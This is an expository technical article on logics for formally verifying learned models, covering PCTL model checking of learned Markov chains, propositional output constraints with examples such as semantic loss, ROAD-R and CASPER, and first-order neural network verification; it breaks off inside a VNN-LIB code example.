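# Logics beyond PCTL for stating safety constraints on learned models

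## Learned models, domain constraints and PCTL

Model checking is an automated method for deciding whether a model of a system satisfies a requirement. The model is typically a graph of states and transitions, and the requirement is a formula in some logic. Engineers first used the method on circuits and communication protocols, whose models people write by hand. Researchers have since applied it to learned models, whose parameters come from data, such as Markov models fitted to driving records, neural networks, perception systems and language models. The requirement is then a domain constraint, which must hold in the field of use regardless of what the data contain. For example, a robot arm must keep its distance from people even if the training data include close calls.

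A program can check such a constraint only if it is written in a formal language, and the choice of language limits which constraints can be expressed. For models with probabilities, the usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A basic PCTL statement bounds a probability, for instance by requiring that a car will eventually change lanes or slow down with probability above 0.99. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, count PCTL among the most popular logics in probabilistic model checking.

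*Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) states constraints on learned models in PCTL and adds that the constraint "can also be provided in first order or other probabilistic extensions of temporal logic". It cites two papers for this, both on chance-constrained temporal logic, a language for controllers with uncertain perception. This is one of many such logics, and whether any of them is worth the extra effort depends on what PCTL already covers.

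### Learning a chain from traces

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another in discrete steps. The next move depends only on the current state. Each state has labels, which logicians call atomic propositions. A label such as "reducedSpeed" is true or false in a given state.

The running example is a seven-state chain from *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues. It models what an automatic car does when a slow car appears in front of it.

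| State | What the car is doing | Labels | Next state (illustrative probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | initial state | keepSpeed, keepLane | S1 0.49, S2 0.49, S3 0.02 |
| S1 | moving to the left lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S5 0.89, S4 0.10, S3 0.01 |
| S2 | moving to the right lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S6 0.78, S4 0.20, S3 0.02 |
| S3 | same lane, same speed | keepSpeed, keepLane | S4 0.90, S3 0.10 |
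| S4 | same lane, reduced speed | reducedSpeed, keepLane | stays in S4 |
| S5 | has moved to the left lane | changedLane | stays in S5 |
| S6 | has moved to the right lane | changedLane | stays in S6 |

The states and labels come from Ghosh and colleagues. The numbers in the last column are illustrative and reproduce a probability they report for the chain, 0.1817, but other numbers would too.

Learning the chain amounts to counting. The data are traces, meaning recorded sequences of states, here from simulated driving. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of going from state s to state s′ is the number of observed moves from s to s′ divided by the number of all observed moves out of s. SRI International's *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, a patent on the same technique, lists eight sample traces with weights that serve as counts. The trace (0,1,5)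 is a car that starts, moves left and ends up in the left lane, and it has weight 87.22. The two other traces through S1 have weights 98 and 0.98. So the estimate for S1 to S5 is 87.22 / 186.2, or about 0.47. (These sample weights give a different chain from the table, one in which the car eventually slows down with probability of about 0.43.)

A person chooses the model's states, possible transitions and state labels beforehand, and only the numbers are learned from data. No formula can refer to a distinction that those choices leave out.

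The same method is now used for agents built on large language models. *ProbGuard* (2025) collects the predicates that occur in the constraint, turns each agent trace into a sequence of abstract states according to which predicates hold, and counts consecutive pairs of states. It then smooths the counts so that a transition does not get probability zero just because it was not observed, and keeps sampling traces until the chain meets a chosen error bound at a chosen confidence. Labels in such a chain might be "authenticated" or "budget_exceeded", two examples from the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

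A model checker's verdict on a fitted Markov chain applies to the agent only as far as the chain matches the agent's behaviour. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to agent traces and compares the predicted distribution of the time to success with the observed one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, showed no significant mismatch on any of seven agent frameworks (the lowest p-value was 0.78). This is reassuring about timing, but it does not show that the agent's next step depends only on its current state.

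### Adding choice: MDPs and policies

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses an action in each state, and the action sets the probabilities of the next state. The counting rule is the same, but applied separately to each state-action pair. A policy is the rule that chooses the action. The verification literature has other names for it, such as scheduler, strategy and adversary, the last used by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

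The 2018 paper by Ghosh and colleagues gives a small example in which a car must get around a van and return to its lane. The car can drive forward, change lanes to the left or change lanes to the right. The reward is learned as well, through inverse reinforcement learning. The program infers a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstration, then computes the best policy for that reward. When the car is in the cell just behind the van, the resulting policy drives it forward into the van.

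Under the standard reading, a PCTL bound on an MDP must hold for every policy. A ban on collisions therefore fails in this example whatever policy is learned, because driving forward behind the van is always an available action. To test the learned policy, one has to apply it to the MDP and check the resulting Markov chain.

### Syntax and meaning of PCTL

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula Φ is true or false of one state. A path formula φ is true or false of one infinite run, that is, one endless sequence of states. The grammar is short:

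Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P⋈b(φ)

φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U≤h Φ₂ | Φ₁ U Φ₂

Here a is an atomic proposition, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥, b is a number between 0 and 1, and h is a whole number of steps. "Or" can be defined from "not" and "and".

The path formulas have the following meanings:

- X Φ ("next") is true of a run if Φ holds in the state after the first.
- Φ₁ U≤h Φ₂ ("bounded until") is true if the run reaches a state where Φ₂ holds within h steps, and Φ₁ holds in every state before that one.
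- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is the same without the limit on the number of steps.

P⋈b(φ) is a state formula that holds in state s exactly when the probability p that an infinite run from s satisfies φ meets the bound p ⋈ b. The probability of a finite prefix of a run is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and these products determine the probability of every set of runs that a PCTL path formula can define.

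Most constraints in practice use two abbreviations, F and G. F Φ ("eventually") stands for true U Φ. G Φ ("always") means that Φ never fails. The grammar has no negation for path formulas, so P≥b(G Φ) is written as the equivalent P≤1−b(F ¬Φ). For example, a probability of at least 0.99 that nothing bad ever happens is the same as a probability of at most 0.01 that something bad eventually happens.

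In PCTL, X and U take state formulas as their arguments, so each temporal operator must appear directly inside its own P operator. The expression F(changingLane ∧ F reducedSpeed), which is true of runs in which the car starts to change lanes and later slows down, is therefore not a PCTL path formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows it because LTL can combine these operators freely along one run.

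### Two constraints on the lane-change chain

Ghosh and colleagues first require that the car do something about the obstacle:

P>0.99(F(changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed))

The model checker PRISM reports that the learned chain satisfies this. For the chain in the table, the result is almost trivial. Every run ends in S4, S5 or S6 unless it stays in S3 forever, which has probability 0 because each further step in S3 multiplies the probability by 0.1. The probability of ending in one of those three states is therefore 1. It would be 1 under any other transition probabilities that give the move from S3 to S4 some chance of occurring, so the result hardly depends on the driving data.

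Their next constraint is more demanding:

P>0.8(F reducedSpeed)

This fails, because the probability is 0.1817. Here xᵢ is the probability of eventually slowing down from Sᵢ. From S3 the car either slows at once or tries again, so x₃ = 0.9 + 0.1x₃, which gives x₃ = 1. Then x₁ = 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11 and x₂ = 0.20 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.22, so x₀ = 0.49 × 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.22 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.1817. Ghosh and colleagues then alter the chain until it passes.

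The 2018 paper calls the first constraint, on lane changes, a safety property, but it isn't one in the technical sense. "Eventually" expresses reachability, meaning that the run must get to some target. Katoen and colleagues define a safety property as one whose every violation shows up within a finite number of steps, as something bad that no continuation can undo. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out, and their examples include "eventually b, with probability at least 0.5". SRI International's patent accordingly labels the lane-change constraint a liveness property. The 2018 paper itself gives "a car should eventually cross a 4-way intersection" as its example of liveness, a few lines before the lane-change constraint.

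The difference matters in practice. Katoen and colleagues point out that statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs, is limited to safety properties. A sampled run has to end, and a car that has not slowed down by then may still do so later.

Adding a step limit makes the constraint a safety property by the definition above. P>0.99(F≤2(changedLane ∨ reducedSpeed)) requires the car to react within two steps, so two steps are enough to expose any violation. The limit also changes the verdict. On the chain in the table, the car is still in S3 after two steps with probability 0.49 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0167. The probability of having reacted is therefore 0.9833, and the constraint fails, though it holds with a limit of three steps. Ghosh and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that a real controller would use bounded-time versions. The bounded version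 is surely the right one for a car closing in on a truck.

### Checking a formula from the inside out

Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* describes the PCTL model-checking problem as deciding whether a given state of a finite Markov chain satisfies a given state formula. The algorithm starts with the smallest subformulas and works outwards. For each subformula, it finds the set of states where that subformula is true, then treats the subformula as one more label.

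The program reads labels directly from the chain and treats "not" and "and" as operations on sets of states. For P⋈b(X Φ), it adds up, for each state, the probabilities of moving to a state where Φ holds. For a bounded until, it repeats this kind of step h times. For an unbounded until, it solves a system of linear equations like the one for x₀ to x₃ above. In each of these three cases, it compares the result with b and keeps only true or false. The total time grows polynomially with the size of the chain, as Katoen notes, and this is a large part of PCTL's appeal.

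The cost of this economy shows in nested formulas. Suppose someone wants to limit the chance that the car begins a lane change and then ends up slowing down instead. PCTL does not admit F(changingLane ∧ F reducedSpeed), but it does admit a formula that looks close:

P≤0.2(F(changingLane ∧ P>0.15(F reducedSpeed)))

The probability of eventually slowing down is 0.11 from S1 and 0.22 from S2, so the inner statement, P>0.15(F reducedSpeed), is false in S1 and true in S2. Only S1 and S2 are labelled changingLane, so the part inside the outer F is true only in S2. The chain reaches S2 with probability 0.49, which exceeds 0.2, so the formula is false.

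The probability that the engineer had in mind is 0.49 × 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.22 = 0.1617, which is below 0.2, but it never appears in the calculation. Lowering the inner threshold to 0.1 raises the outer probability to 0.98, and raising the threshold to 0.25 reduces the probability to 0. The program replaces 0.11 and 0.22 with "false" and "true", and the outer parts of the formula cannot recover the numbers. Several of the limits of PCTL come from this step, because PCTL cannot carry a probability, or a fact about the past of a particular run, from an inner statement to an outer one.

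### What "PCTL cannot say this" may mean

Logicians compare logics by expressive power, meaning which sets of models each logic can single out. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same models satisfy both. One logic is more expressive than another if it can express everything the other can and also has a formula with no equivalent in the other. Often neither of two logics is more expressive than the other. Konur (2010) reports in *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* that the real-time logics XCTL and MTL can each express some property that the other cannot.

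According to Katoen and colleagues, PCTL's ancestor, computation tree logic (CTL), is incomparable in expressive power with the part of PCTL that uses only the bounds "probability 1" and "probability above 0". CTL has no probabilities and instead quantifies over all runs or some run. On the lane-change chain, the CTL statement "on all runs, the car eventually changes lanes or slows down" is false because one run stays in S3 forever. That run has probability zero, so the PCTL statement "with probability 1, the car eventually changes lanes or slows down" is true.

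All of this concerns every possible model at once. On a single fixed chain, any constraint is trivially equivalent to "true" or "false". So a claim that PCTL cannot express a constraint could mean any of three things.

The claim that no PCTL formula is equivalent to a given constraint is a theorem about the logic and needs a proof. The typical proof gives two models that satisfy the same PCTL formulas, but only one of which satisfies the constraint. In an example from Katoen and colleagues, a process starts in a state labelled a and may end in b or in c. The constraint is that at every finite time it is still possible for the probability of reaching b through a-states to exceed 0.5. In one chain, the process stays in a with probability 0.2 at each step and moves to b or c with probability 0.4 each. The total probability of c approaches 0.5 but never reaches it at any finite time, so the constraint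 holds. In another chain, the process moves immediately to b or c with probability 0.5 each, so the constraint fails after one step. No PCTL formula without "next" distinguishes these two chains. Adding "next" does not make the constraint expressible, because each formula contains only finitely many "next" operators, and ruling out failure at every finite time would take an infinite conjunction.

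PCTL formulas have no meaning for some learned models. An image classifier, for example, maps a picture to a category and has no states or transitions for "next" and "until" to refer to. The constraint that a slight change in brightness must not change the category is simple to write in a logic about inputs and outputs, which need not be stronger than PCTL. Sometimes the same system can be viewed differently so that PCTL applies. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats a language model's token-by-token generation as a Markov chain, which can be checked against PCTL formulas.

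PCTL can express these two constraints only after a change to the model. The first is that the car should rarely end up in the right lane. S5 and S6 both have changedLane as their only label and behave identically from then on, so no PCTL formula can distinguish them. Adding the label "rightLane" to S6 fixes this. The second constraint, on abandoned lane changes, takes more work. It requires splitting S3 and S4 into two copies each, one for cars that have tried to change lanes, labelled "tried", and one for cars that have not. The constraint can then be written in PCTL as P≤0.2(F(tried ∧ reducedSpeed)). The probability of reaching such a state is 0.1617, which the nested formula did not capture, so the constraint holds.

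The general form of this trick is the product construction. A small automaton reads the run and records whatever is needed to check the constraint, and the checker works on pairs of a chain state and an automaton state. This works in principle, but Ghosh and colleagues decline to use it because the number of states often grows exponentially. If someone learns the enlarged chain afresh from traces, the same data must also cover more transitions, so each estimate rests on fewer observations.

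## Propositional constraints on a model's outputs

Propositional logic builds formulas from labels using only "not", "and" and "or". Every such formula is a PCTL state formula without the P operator, so propositional logic adds nothing to PCTL on a Markov chain. It would be of little use there anyway, because whoever builds the lane-change chain also assigns the labels and can see by reading the list that no state has both keepSpeed and reducedSpeed.

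Propositional formulas become useful when a model predicts the labels rather than a person choosing them. A network that assigns several labels to an image may label the same traffic light both red and green. Testing its outputs against the formula ¬(red ∧ green) detects this error.

PCTL could express this test indirectly. For each image, one could build a Markov chain that goes in one step from the image to each possible combination of labels, then bound the probability of X ¬(red ∧ green). With 41 labels, each chain would have 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) end states. The propositional methods compute the same probability and are designed to avoid listing every combination.

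### The probability of a formula

A network with n yes-or-no labels typically outputs n numbers, where pᵢ is the probability that label i is true. The simplest reading treats the labels as independent once the image is given. An assignment y makes each label true or false, and the probability of a formula φ is the summed probability of the assignments that satisfy it:

Pr(φ) = Σ over all y that satisfy φ of w₁(y) × … × wₙ(y)

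Here wᵢ(y) is pᵢ if y makes label i true and 1 − pᵢ if y makes it false. Logicians call this sum a weighted model count, because in logic a "model" of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula true.

Suppose a network gives label a probability 0.9 and label b probability 0.8, and the rule is "not both".

| Assignment | Probability | Allowed by the rule | Probability given that the rule holds |
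|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.72 | no | 0 |
| a only | 0.18 | yes | 0.64 |
| b only | 0.08 | yes | 0.29 |
| neither | 0.02 | yes | 0.07 |

The allowed rows add up to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, which is the probability of the rule.

The table doubles with each extra label, and the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula. Programs therefore compile the formula into a circuit, replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, and feed in the probabilities. These replacements do not work directly on a formula as people usually write it. The rule ¬a ∨ ¬b would give 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, because the sum counts the "neither" row twice. The equivalent formula ¬a ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) gives the correct 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

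In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) name the two properties that make the replacement valid. The branches of every "or" must be mutually exclusive, and the branches of every "and" must share no labels. Computing the probability then takes time linear in the size of the circuit. Compilation is efficient if the links between labels are sparse enough (technically, if the constraint has bounded treewidth), but some constraints produce enormous circuits.

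### A penalty during training

Xu and colleagues use the weighted model count to train networks. Their semantic loss is −log Pr(φ), up to a constant factor. In the example it is −ln 0.28 = 1.27, and it would be 0 if the network were certain to obey the rule. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss. The slope of the semantic loss is 0.8 / 0.28 = 2.9 with respect to the probability of a and 0.9 / 0.28 = 3.2 with respect to that of b, so training pushes both probabilities down, and that of b slightly harder.

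The penalty does not require the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The network reached 98.38% accuracy, compared with 78.46% when it was trained on the labelled images alone.

An older kind of penalty replaces "and" and "or" with the operations of fuzzy logic. These operations take little compute, but the penalty depends on how the formula is written. In the example, "a" has the value 0.9, so if "and" is multiplication, "a and a" gets 0.81, although it means the same as "a". Semantic loss gives equivalent formulas the same value.

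Neither kind of penalty guarantees anything about a single output. If a network gives a and b probability 0.55 each, the rule holds with probability 0.70 and the semantic loss is only 0.36, yet a program that accepts every label above 0.5 will accept both and break the rule. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid, semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 6.99% to 69.89%, a large gain that still left about three in ten outputs breaking the constraint.

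### Layers that make violation impossible

The alternative is to build the rule into the last layer of the network. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an assignment y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the network's own distribution over assignments, c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the constraint and 0 if not, and Z(x) is the weighted model count of the constraint under q. The last column of the table above is this calculation for the rule "not both", with each allowed row divided by 0.28. The distribution q need not treat labels as independent, and Ahmed and colleagues use a richer one.

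An assignment that violates the constraint now has probability zero for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. However, the layer guarantees only consistency with the constraint. In the example, the network put 72% of its probability on a contradiction, but the layer's output assigns 64% to "a only" and no longer shows the contradiction. An engineer can detect such cases by also recording Z(x), since a low value is a sign that the network's predictions conflict with the constraint.

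Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the video game Warcraft II, where a network must find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 by 12 grid. The plain network produced a valid path in 56.9% of cases, the network with semantic loss in 61.2%, and the one with the layer in 100%. The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference path rose from 55.0% for the plain network to 78.2% with the layer. The layer's drawback is its running time, which grows with the product of the sizes of the circuits for q and for the constraint. Even for this small grid, the constraint circuit had size 10¹⁰.

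Other layers do not use the circuit. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, proposes one that makes any neural network comply with a given set of requirements by design. The layer moves each label's score into the interval that the requirements allow.

### ROAD-R: 243 rules for street scenes

The best-known test of such constraints on driving data is *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It consists of 22 dashcam videos of about eight minutes each, in which people have drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels for what the thing is, what it is doing and where it is. The dataset adds 243 propositional requirements on these labels. Of these, 214 each rule out a pair of labels, such as "A motorbike cannot be a bus" and "A traffic light cannot turn left" (as worded in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024).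 Others list alternatives, for instance that anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the requirements allow 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label sets, or about one in 440,000.

The team kept a requirement only if every box in the dataset satisfied it. They therefore dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, because errors in the human labels violated it. They also left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians ignore. Leaving it out was also wise because enforcing it on a detector's output would only stop the detector from reporting people who cross elsewhere, the people a car most needs to detect. Rules for a perception system therefore have to describe what is possible, and rules about what ought to happen belong in the part of the system that acts.

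Giunchiglia and colleagues ran six video detectors and found that more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one requirement, whatever threshold they used for accepting a label, and 99% did at a threshold of 0.9. Many of these failures may be missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no accepted labels breaks exactly two requirements, that everything has an agent label and that every agent except a traffic light has a location, and the average prediction also broke about two. Some failures were contradictions, though, since all six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green.

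The team then tried both remedies. They used three versions of fuzzy logic for the penalty. To guarantee compliance, they passed each prediction to a solver, which changed labels until all 243 rules held. Finding the smallest such change is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for the general case, but with 41 labels the solver took about a millisecond at most.

Accuracy was measured as frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right boxes and ranks the right labels highly. The best detector scored 30.78 without any rules, 31.78 with the best penalty alone, 30.78 with the best correction alone and 31.81 with both. The penalty therefore produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy, but penalties alone did not noticeably reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule, so the compliance came entirely from the correction. Across the six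 detectors, the best combination of penalty and correction raised the score by between 0.19 and 1.38 points. These figures are for the best settings the team tried, so the smaller gains are weak evidence of improvement.

Having the solver flip as few labels as possible lowered every detector's score. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this loss by setting a higher penalty for flipping labels that the detector usually gets right.

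*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses a small part of the same data to check a different property, namely whether a slight change to the image can alter the combined output of the networks and the rules. The experiment covers 3,143 frames and four labels: red light, car in front, stop and move forward. Verification time hardly depended on the size of the change allowed.

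### Larger constraints and harder tests

Most of ROAD-R's rules connect only two labels, while the newest work studies larger or more interconnected constraints. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that sets the output variables one at a time. The layer keeps the network's most probable value for a variable if it is compatible with the values already chosen. Otherwise, it picks the most probable compatible value and shifts the probabilities just enough to rank that value first. For example, if a network assigns probabilities of 0.3 to yellow, 0.5 to red and 0.2 to blue, but the shape must be yellow, the layer changes them to roughly 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2.

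For this to work, an early choice must never leave a later variable without any allowed value. CASPER ensures this by deriving extra constraints in advance, once for each set of rules. The computation this requires grows exponentially with what Konathala and colleagues call the conflict width, roughly the largest number of earlier variables that can restrict a single later one. The semantic probabilistic layer aims for the most probable allowed output overall, but CASPER may miss it because it makes a series of locally best choices.

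CASPER's advantage is scale. On Warcraft grids of 30 by 30 cells, a plain network found a valid path 6.4% of the time and CASPER 100% of the time, while the semantic probabilistic layer and CCN+ both exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. Only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were also minimum-cost, so most were valid but not correct. The 100% was measured after Konathala and colleagues removed loops from every method's paths, since the formula permitted walks that visit a cell twice.

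On the smaller grid, they also tested the layer in training alone and at inference alone. Adding it to a trained network without retraining gave the lowest-weight path in 78.3% of cases, compared with 78.7% when the layer was also used in training. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, only 60.5% of the paths were valid, slightly fewer than for a network that had never had it, so the network had evidently not learned the rule.

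In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) call ROAD-R's constraints "very simple" and generate artificial tasks whose difficulty they can set. One setting is the number of clauses per label, where a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. They count an output as accurate only if every label is right, and compare each method with a plain network that ignores the constraint.

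| Method | Guarantees the constraint | Accuracy change, 2 clauses per label (points) | Accuracy change, 4 clauses per label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ layer | yes | +1.02 | −1.58 |
| Solver that makes the smallest repair | yes | +3.86 | +1.60 |
| Network that predicts labels in sequence | no | +7.48 | +3.14 |

The smallest repair helped here but hurt on ROAD-R, probably because the two evaluations measure accuracy differently. The measure used here counts an output as correct only if every label is right. If the true labels always satisfy the constraint, an output that violates it has at least one wrong label and already counts as a failure, so repairing it cannot lower the score. ROAD-R uses average precision, which scores labels separately, so a repair that flips the wrong label lowers the score.

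The sequential network, in the last row of the table, poses a bigger challenge to the case for constraint layers. It isn't given the formula, but it predicts each label using the labels before it, so it can learn from examples that two labels exclude each other. With two clauses per label, it broke the constraint in 1.12% of outputs, compared with 10.46% for the plain network. With four clauses per label, it never broke the constraint in the test. More training data also reduces the benefit of enforcement. The solver's gain was 6.14 points with 400 training examples and 1.70 with 16,000. The case for a hard constraint therefore rests less on accuracy than on the guarantee that outputs will satisfy it, which no test set can provide. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining the sequential network with the solver, which seems the obvious thing to try.

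### Time and unknown numbers of objects

Every ROAD-R requirement concerns the labels of one box in one frame. A rule that a car indicating left must eventually turn or stop indicating concerns many frames, and propositional logic has no "next" or "eventually" operator to connect them. For a clip of fixed length, each frame can have its own copy of the labels, but no finite number of copies can express "eventually" without a deadline. The ROAD-R detectors process eight-frame clips, which would need 8 × 41 = 328 labels for a single object.

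A similar problem arises when the number of objects varies. One example is the rule that if any light for this lane is red, every car in the lane must be stopping. A propositional formula can express this rule for a frame with one light and three cars, but the next frame may contain five cars and need a different formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues list constraints that relate several inputs as a significant gap in their generator, and they consider such constraints critical for fairness and for data that unfold over time. A single formula for every frame needs variables that stand for objects and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", which first-order logic provides.

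## First-order constraints on a neural network's inputs and outputs

In neural network verification, the variables of first-order logic stand for the real numbers that go into the network, such as sensor readings or pixel values, rather than for objects such as cars and traffic lights. First-order logic has two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists").

The network appears in the formula as a function symbol f, so f(x) is the network's output for the input x. A typical constraint has the form

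∀x (pre(x) → post(x, f(x)))

The precondition pre(x) selects a region of inputs, and the postcondition post(x, f(x)) restricts the output for every input in that region. Both consist of inequalities combined using "not", "and" and "or". The variable x usually stands for a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ.

### Robustness, output bounds and monotonicity

Local robustness requires that small changes to a given input x₀ leave the network's classification unchanged. Suppose the network computes a score fⱼ for each class j and picks the class with the highest score, and c is the correct class for x₀. The constraint is then

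∀x (|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i → f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every j ≠ c)

The words "for every i" and "for every j" abbreviate finite chains of "and", so x is the only quantified variable.

Constraints on controllers can be more specific. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, consider a car on a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. A network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, both in metres from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. It must satisfy

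∀(s, r) (|s| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |r| ≤ 3.25 → |f(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25)

The numbers follow from the requirement that the car never leave the road. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. Without steering, the car would repeat its last sideways move, p − q, apart from the change in wind h, so its next position is p + (p − q) + h + f(s, r). Now write the network's output as −2s + r + d, where the constraint guarantees |d| < 1.25. Since s is p plus a sensor error e and r is q plus an error e′, the positions cancel and the next position is h + d − 2e + e′. The car is then less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres from the middle, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is therefore below 3.25 again, and the argument repeats at every step. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no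 wind, it stays on the road forever. A constraint on a single call to the network thus supports an "always" claim about the whole system, although the formula contains no temporal operator.

Monotonicity means that a larger input never produces a smaller output:

∀x ∀x′ (x ≤ x′ → f(x) ≤ f(x′))

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list monotonicity as a constraint for networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. The formula applies the network f to two inputs, and no constraint on one input at a time can replace it. A constraint on single inputs amounts to a set of allowed pairs (x, f(x)). Every constant function is monotone, so this set would have to contain every possible pair, and it would then allow decreasing functions too. Comparing two runs of a probabilistic system requires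 two variables for a similar reason.

### Why PCTL does not apply

A network with continuous inputs, such as an image classifier, has no states or transitions for a PCTL formula to describe. An engineer can still use PCTL by choosing a finite grid of inputs and treating each one as a state, labelled "ok" if the postcondition holds when the network runs on that input. If a start state moves to every grid state with positive probability, P≥1(X ok) is true in the start state exactly when the constraint holds on the whole grid.

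A network's outputs at the grid points do not determine its outputs between them. The function max(0, 20x − 10) − 2 max(0, 20x − 11) + max(0, 20x − 12), which a network with three neurons can compute, is 0 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 but 1 at x = 0.55. A finer grid would reveal this spike but not a narrower one, and fine grids are infeasible for images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

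A first-order constraint contains no probability, so one violating input makes it false even if that input would never occur in use, whereas a PCTL formula that requires a probability of at least 0.99 can hold despite some failures. Engineers therefore usually state robustness for a small region around one image, not for all images at once.

### Searching for a counterexample

To check a constraint, a solver negates it and looks for an input that satisfies the negation:

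∃x (pre(x) ∧ ¬post(x, f(x)))

Any input in the region that violates the constraint is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the constraint holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute max(0, z) from a weighted sum z. Take a network with one such neuron, f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), and the requirement that f(x) ≤ 1 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A counterexample would be an x between 0 and 1 with f(x) > 1. The solver splits the search into two cases:

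- If 2x − 1 ≤ 0, the output is 0, which is not greater than 1.
- If 2x − 1 ≥ 0, the output is 2x − 1. This exceeds 1 only if x > 1, which the precondition rules out.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the requirement holds. Within each case only linear inequalities remain, and standard algorithms solve those quickly.

A solver can also represent the choice of case with a variable φ that is either 0 or 1. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) uses this encoding for a network that sets the ankle angle of a prosthetic leg. For the neuron above, with output y, the encoding is y ≥ 0, y ≥ 2x − 1, y ≤ 2x − 1 + (1 − φ) and y ≤ φ. Setting φ = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting φ = 1 forces y to be 2x − 1. General-purpose optimisation software can then do the search. The paper uses this search to adjust the network's weights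 rather than to verify all inputs. Its guarantee is a conjunction of statements about the 150 samples given to the solver in each experiment, which is much weaker than a ∀x statement.

The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each neuron. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 ReLUs each, so each network could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). No method is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks translates propositional formulas into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also quickly decide whether any given propositional formula can be satisfied.

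### Computing bounds instead of cases

Solvers can often avoid splitting into cases by computing bounds. In the one-neuron example, x lies between 0 and 1, so 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 1. These bounds prove the requirement.

However, simple intervals soon become too loose. Consider g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x), again with the requirement that the output be at most 1 for x between 0 and 1. The requirement is true, but each neuron can reach 1 on its own, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is too high because the two neurons cannot both be large for the same x.

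Linear bounds retain the dependence on x. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives an upper bound of x for the first neuron, and substituting z = 1 − 2x gives 1 − x for the second. The bounds add up to x + (1 − x) = 1, which proves the requirement.

When linear bounds are also too loose, the verifier splits the input region or separates the two cases of a neuron, then computes new bounds for each part, which are tighter because each part is smaller. This method, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves the requirement on every part, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

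### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

Most verifiers accept constraints in VNN-LIB, a shared format whose version 2.0 Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the constraint itself. After a line with the version number, the file for the one-neuron example would be:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
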